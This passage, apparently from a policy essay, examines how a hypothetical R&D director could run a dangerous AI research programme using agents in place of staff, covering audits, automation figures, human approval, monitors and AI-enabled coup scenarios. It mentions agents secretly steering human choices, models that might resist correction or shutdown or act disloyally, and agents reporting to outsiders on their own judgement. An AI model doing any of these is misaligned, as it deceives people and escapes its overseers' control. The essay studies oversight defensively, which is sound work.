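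The EU Code is stricter about roles. Much like the three lines of defence, it requires companies to assign responsibility for owning systemic risks, monitoring them and checking that the arrangements work. It gives the head of research as an example of a risk owner. The executive responsible for monitoring must not run the activities that create the risk, so an R&D director could not both own a risk and monitor it. The board must also receive the results of the checks.

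If a company followed these rules well, its board might learn of the director's programme while it was under way. Regulators would probably learn later or not at all. Companies normally send the AI Office a report on a model by the time they put it on the market, and the preamble to the AI Act suggests that a model used only internally may not count as being on the market. Meta has refused to sign the Code, though the Act still applies to the company.

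New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3m for repeated violations. The state would learn of an accident sooner, but the act would do little to reveal a programme that had not yet gone wrong. It would still give a director who wanted to avoid attention a reason to prevent accidents.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. From January 2028, SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500m in revenue to hire independent auditors to check their compliance and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A nine-month project started in December 2026 would finish before this requirement took effect. An auditor might catch a later project by comparing the company's records with its framework and noticing that a required review had never taken place.

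An auditor can only hold a company to what its framework requires. The director's programme would violate a framework that requires a safety review before any internal use, but if the framework requires reviews only "as appropriate", the company can argue that a small research project did not need one. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such vague language, so the Illinois audits may achieve little unless companies make firmer commitments, and expecting an audit gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

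California passed a law in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management and independent evaluation. If Congress also set a minimum standard for companies' frameworks, companies could not make an audit easier to pass by promising less.

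## When AI systems replace the director's staff

Auditors, evaluators and regulators learn much of what they know about a project from the people working on it. Any of these workers can also refuse to continue, so a director who needs a large staff has to keep many people willing and quiet.

If each person on a dangerous programme has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 70% with a staff of 40, but only 14% with a staff of five.

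Colleagues rarely decide independently, because they hear the same reassurances and may each wait for someone more senior to speak. If the director's explanation satisfies everybody half the time, and otherwise each person has a 6% chance of reporting, each person's overall chance is still 3%, but the chance of a report from the team of 40 drops from 70% to 46%. For the team of five it hardly changes, from 14% to 13%. A large staff is still the better check, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence implies.

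Five people who see the whole project may also understand its dangers better than 40 who each see a part. If this raised each person's chance of reporting to 10%, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the five would report. But the director can choose five people much more carefully than 40.

AI could shrink the team further. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still set the direction, and it believes it is on this path. Even at the lower figure, a programme that now needs 40 people would take less than half of one person's time, so the director could run it alone.

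### How much research AI systems do

In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Led" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

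None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it to use. AL4 would be enough for the director, because a programme at that level still requires a supervisor and the director would willingly be the only one.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026),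 OpenAI's research department was logging 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

Both companies were reporting on themselves. Anthropic calculated its figure from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Both were also raising money, so they had reason to look advanced, though they also had reason to look safe.

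The success rates in OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration*, make its claim sound more modest. By October its agents were completing 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

These failures matter less if the supervisor can recognise a good result. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, a supervisor who could do this would need about two attempts per task on average, while one who couldn't, and who accepted every first attempt, would get three tasks in a row right only 10% of the time. Two attempts is optimistic, because real agents may fail at the same task repeatedly. Still, an R&D director is better placed than almost anyone to recognise a good result.

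Agents are also cheap compared with the project. In October, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by agent use each used at least $23,000 worth of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, one researcher's use over nine months of working days would cost about $4.4m, roughly 2% of the director's $200m.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Nobody had to make the trade, so they may have overstated what they would accept. But a team of 40 that made the trade would have 24 people left, and the chance of a report would fall from 70% to 52%.

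The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. It found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

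METR nevertheless estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. These figures are very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the pace as 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR gave little weight to Slack polls in which employees thought the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

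Outsiders can't check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish argued that publishing it would show other companies how to speed up, which is a sensible reason. In an earlier review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The director's staff could likewise shrink a great deal before any system could replace the director.

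### Choosing research and approving it

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean a company's gradual delegation of research to AI agents. A company can delegate the work, the review of that work, and the decisions about it. The paper divides these decisions into two types. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving actions that would be very harmful or hard to reverse if they were mistakes, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model internally or weakening the monitoring of agents.

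Agents have begun to take over some decisions about research direction. In one Anthropic project, they designed every experiment, although a person chose the overall direction. There is much less evidence that agents authorise anything important. Pistillo and colleagues write that humans, mostly senior staff and safety committees, still make the consequential decisions.

Their executive summary goes further, claiming that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. They infer this partly from Anthropic's 26%, but at that level of automation a person still supervises the work and approves the results. The claim is more convincing as a forecast. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the agents carried on without it, those sessions could finish in a fifth of the time.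 A company in a race will be tempted to remove the approvals that cause the wait.

A company can also keep human approval in name but lose it in practice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure may overstate the agent's influence. Still, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person has formal authority, but the agent that supplies the information has much of the real authority.

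Companies have gone much further in delegating review. Staff at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, at most one in a million of the 50 to 100 million that Pistillo and colleagues estimate for its main internal platform. Automated monitors choose those transcripts, and people reading at random would find very little, so the low share isn't alarming in itself. The more important figures are how many dangerous cases the monitors miss and how many the reviewers miss among those they see. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers.

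One proposal is to plant known flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing images of fictitious weapons on their screens. The same proposal calls for companies to measure how long people take to review a problem and fix it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

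Recognising a problem can take far longer. With the Hugging Face attack, it took OpenAI from May to July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

For authorisation, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may make. Companies would test whether the human approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals, and disclose any case in which an AI agent made one of the listed decisions anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. For direction-setting, companies would report how much compute agents can use at their own discretion, and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

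Reporting each line of research separately would be the most useful of these measures against the director. Even if AI leads 26% of a company's work on average, it could lead all the work in one personal research programme. Nobody could see that programme from the average, but someone who saw it listed separately might ask who was supervising it.

The limits on authorisation would do less to restrain the director, because Pistillo and colleagues designed them to stop agents from taking control. If a rule requires only that a person approve a large training run, the director can satisfy it by signing. To restrain the director, the list would have to name who must approve each decision, including at least one person from outside the research department.

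### How a small group could gain power

Some researchers worry about dangers far larger than a single research programme. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could automate AI research internally and gain power unnoticed until it disrupted democratic institutions. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider a more abrupt danger, that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Those who might do so include political and military leaders as well as the heads of AI projects. The two arguments depend on similar premises.

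1. **People who seize power have needed many others to help.** Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse, which makes a seizure of power harder. This protection has often failed, since many people obey orders they dislike. But the premise only requires that refusal sometimes makes a difference, which is hard to deny.

2. **AI will be able to do the work of those people.** It can't yet, as the success rates at OpenAI show. A small group would also still depend on power stations, chip factories, banks and courts, none of which a research agent can replace. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about future systems that are more capable than people in most respects. Stix and colleagues can begin with less, because AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so the company has a strong incentive to automate their work early.

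3. **A few people will control these systems before anyone else has comparable ones.** Stix and colleagues expect an early lead to grow, because the best AI helps to build better AI, and they think companies may release less of it to outsiders. At METR's range of speeds, a company that alone accelerated for a year would gain between about four months and two years on rivals who continued at the old pace. But rivals use agents too, so the actual gain would be smaller.

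4. **The systems will obey those few people.** Davidson and his co-authors discuss systems that are openly loyal to a leader and systems whose loyalty nobody else knows about. A company can train its models to refuse such loyalty. The models may also not be reliably loyal to anyone, since no company knows how to guarantee that they pursue the aims it intends. That would make the group's plan less likely to succeed, but the group might then lose control of its systems and leave everyone else in greater danger.

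5. **Nobody will stop the group in time.** Governments, cloud companies and investors can all cut off something the group needs, and they may have powerful AI of their own. They would first have to notice, though, and an internal system leaves few public traces.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about 17%, while someone who gave each premise 40% would give it 1%. So people can agree about most of the argument and still disagree greatly about how much to worry.

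To pursue dangerous research without staff, the R&D director needs only AI systems that can do research and will follow the director's instructions. This doesn't require the company to leave its rivals behind or a government to fall. The evidence from 2026 supports this narrower argument much better than the broader one, although AI agents still need a lot of supervision.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to adopt rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several parties so that no small group has sole access. Stix and colleagues want companies to specify who may use each internal system and for what, and to tell selected employees and government agencies about a system's capabilities before using it internally. Some people would then know about the director's system even if AI had replaced the staff who would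 normally have known.

### Agents that refuse or report

Companies could also try to build a check into the agents by training them to refuse dangerous work or report it. But 40 agents would be a weaker check than 40 colleagues, because copies of one model with the same instructions will usually reach the same judgement. If 40 colleagues each had an independent 3% chance of objecting to the programme, the chance that at least one would object would be about 70%, whereas for 40 copies of a model with the same 3% chance it would be close to 3%.

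But a company can change a model's behaviour far more easily than it can make its employees braver. If training raised the model's chance of objecting to 90%, one model would be a better check than the 40 people. Using models from different developers would add some independence, but they would not be fully independent because developers train them in similar ways on similar data.

Anthropic already has an automated monitor that checks every action agents take on its main internal platform and can block any of them on the company's behalf. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. The published figures do not show how many of the blocked decisions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones the monitor let through.

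Reporting is harder to get right. With a billion decisions a month, one false alarm per million would produce 1,000 mistaken reports, about five times as many cases as Anthropic's reviewers now see. The company could tell agents to report only when nearly certain, but they would then miss a programme that looked like ordinary research until late in its development.

The agents also need someone to report to other than their supervisor, who would be the director. An agent that contacts regulators or journalists on its own judgement could expose the company's secrets whenever it made a mistake or somebody deceived it. Few companies would accept that risk so soon after their agents broke into other people's systems. A fixed channel to internal audit or the board's safety committee would avoid both problems, provided the director could not close it.

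An employee fired for refusing an order can still tell someone why they refused. If a model refuses, the director may be able to retrain it or switch to a version that complies, and there is no former employee to go to the attorney general. The director may also learn from the refusal which instructions to change. Whether the director can replace or retrain the agents therefore matters more than how often they object.

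Companies need to be able to correct a model, because its objections may be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a draft code of conduct that Microsoft AI published in September, under which models must never resist correction or shutdown. A model could follow that rule and still decline to help the director, since declining to help isn't resisting correction. But the rule would also require it to accept a correction that made it stop declining, so its refusal is a safeguard only if the director doesn't have the right to correct it.

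Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for the standing instructions that agents carry out. They also admire the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. An equivalent rule for AI agents would forbid the research department from retraining or replacing a model for objecting, unless someone outside the department agreed. The rule would also have to cover the monitors because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, users of some monitoring software can choose what it blocks and which exceptions it makes.

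A security team could take over the agents' instructions and the monitors' settings without slowing research much. It could not easily take over training, because that is the research department's main job. But training can change what a model refuses to do, so someone outside the department would have to test each new version with requests it should refuse, including some that appear to come from the director.
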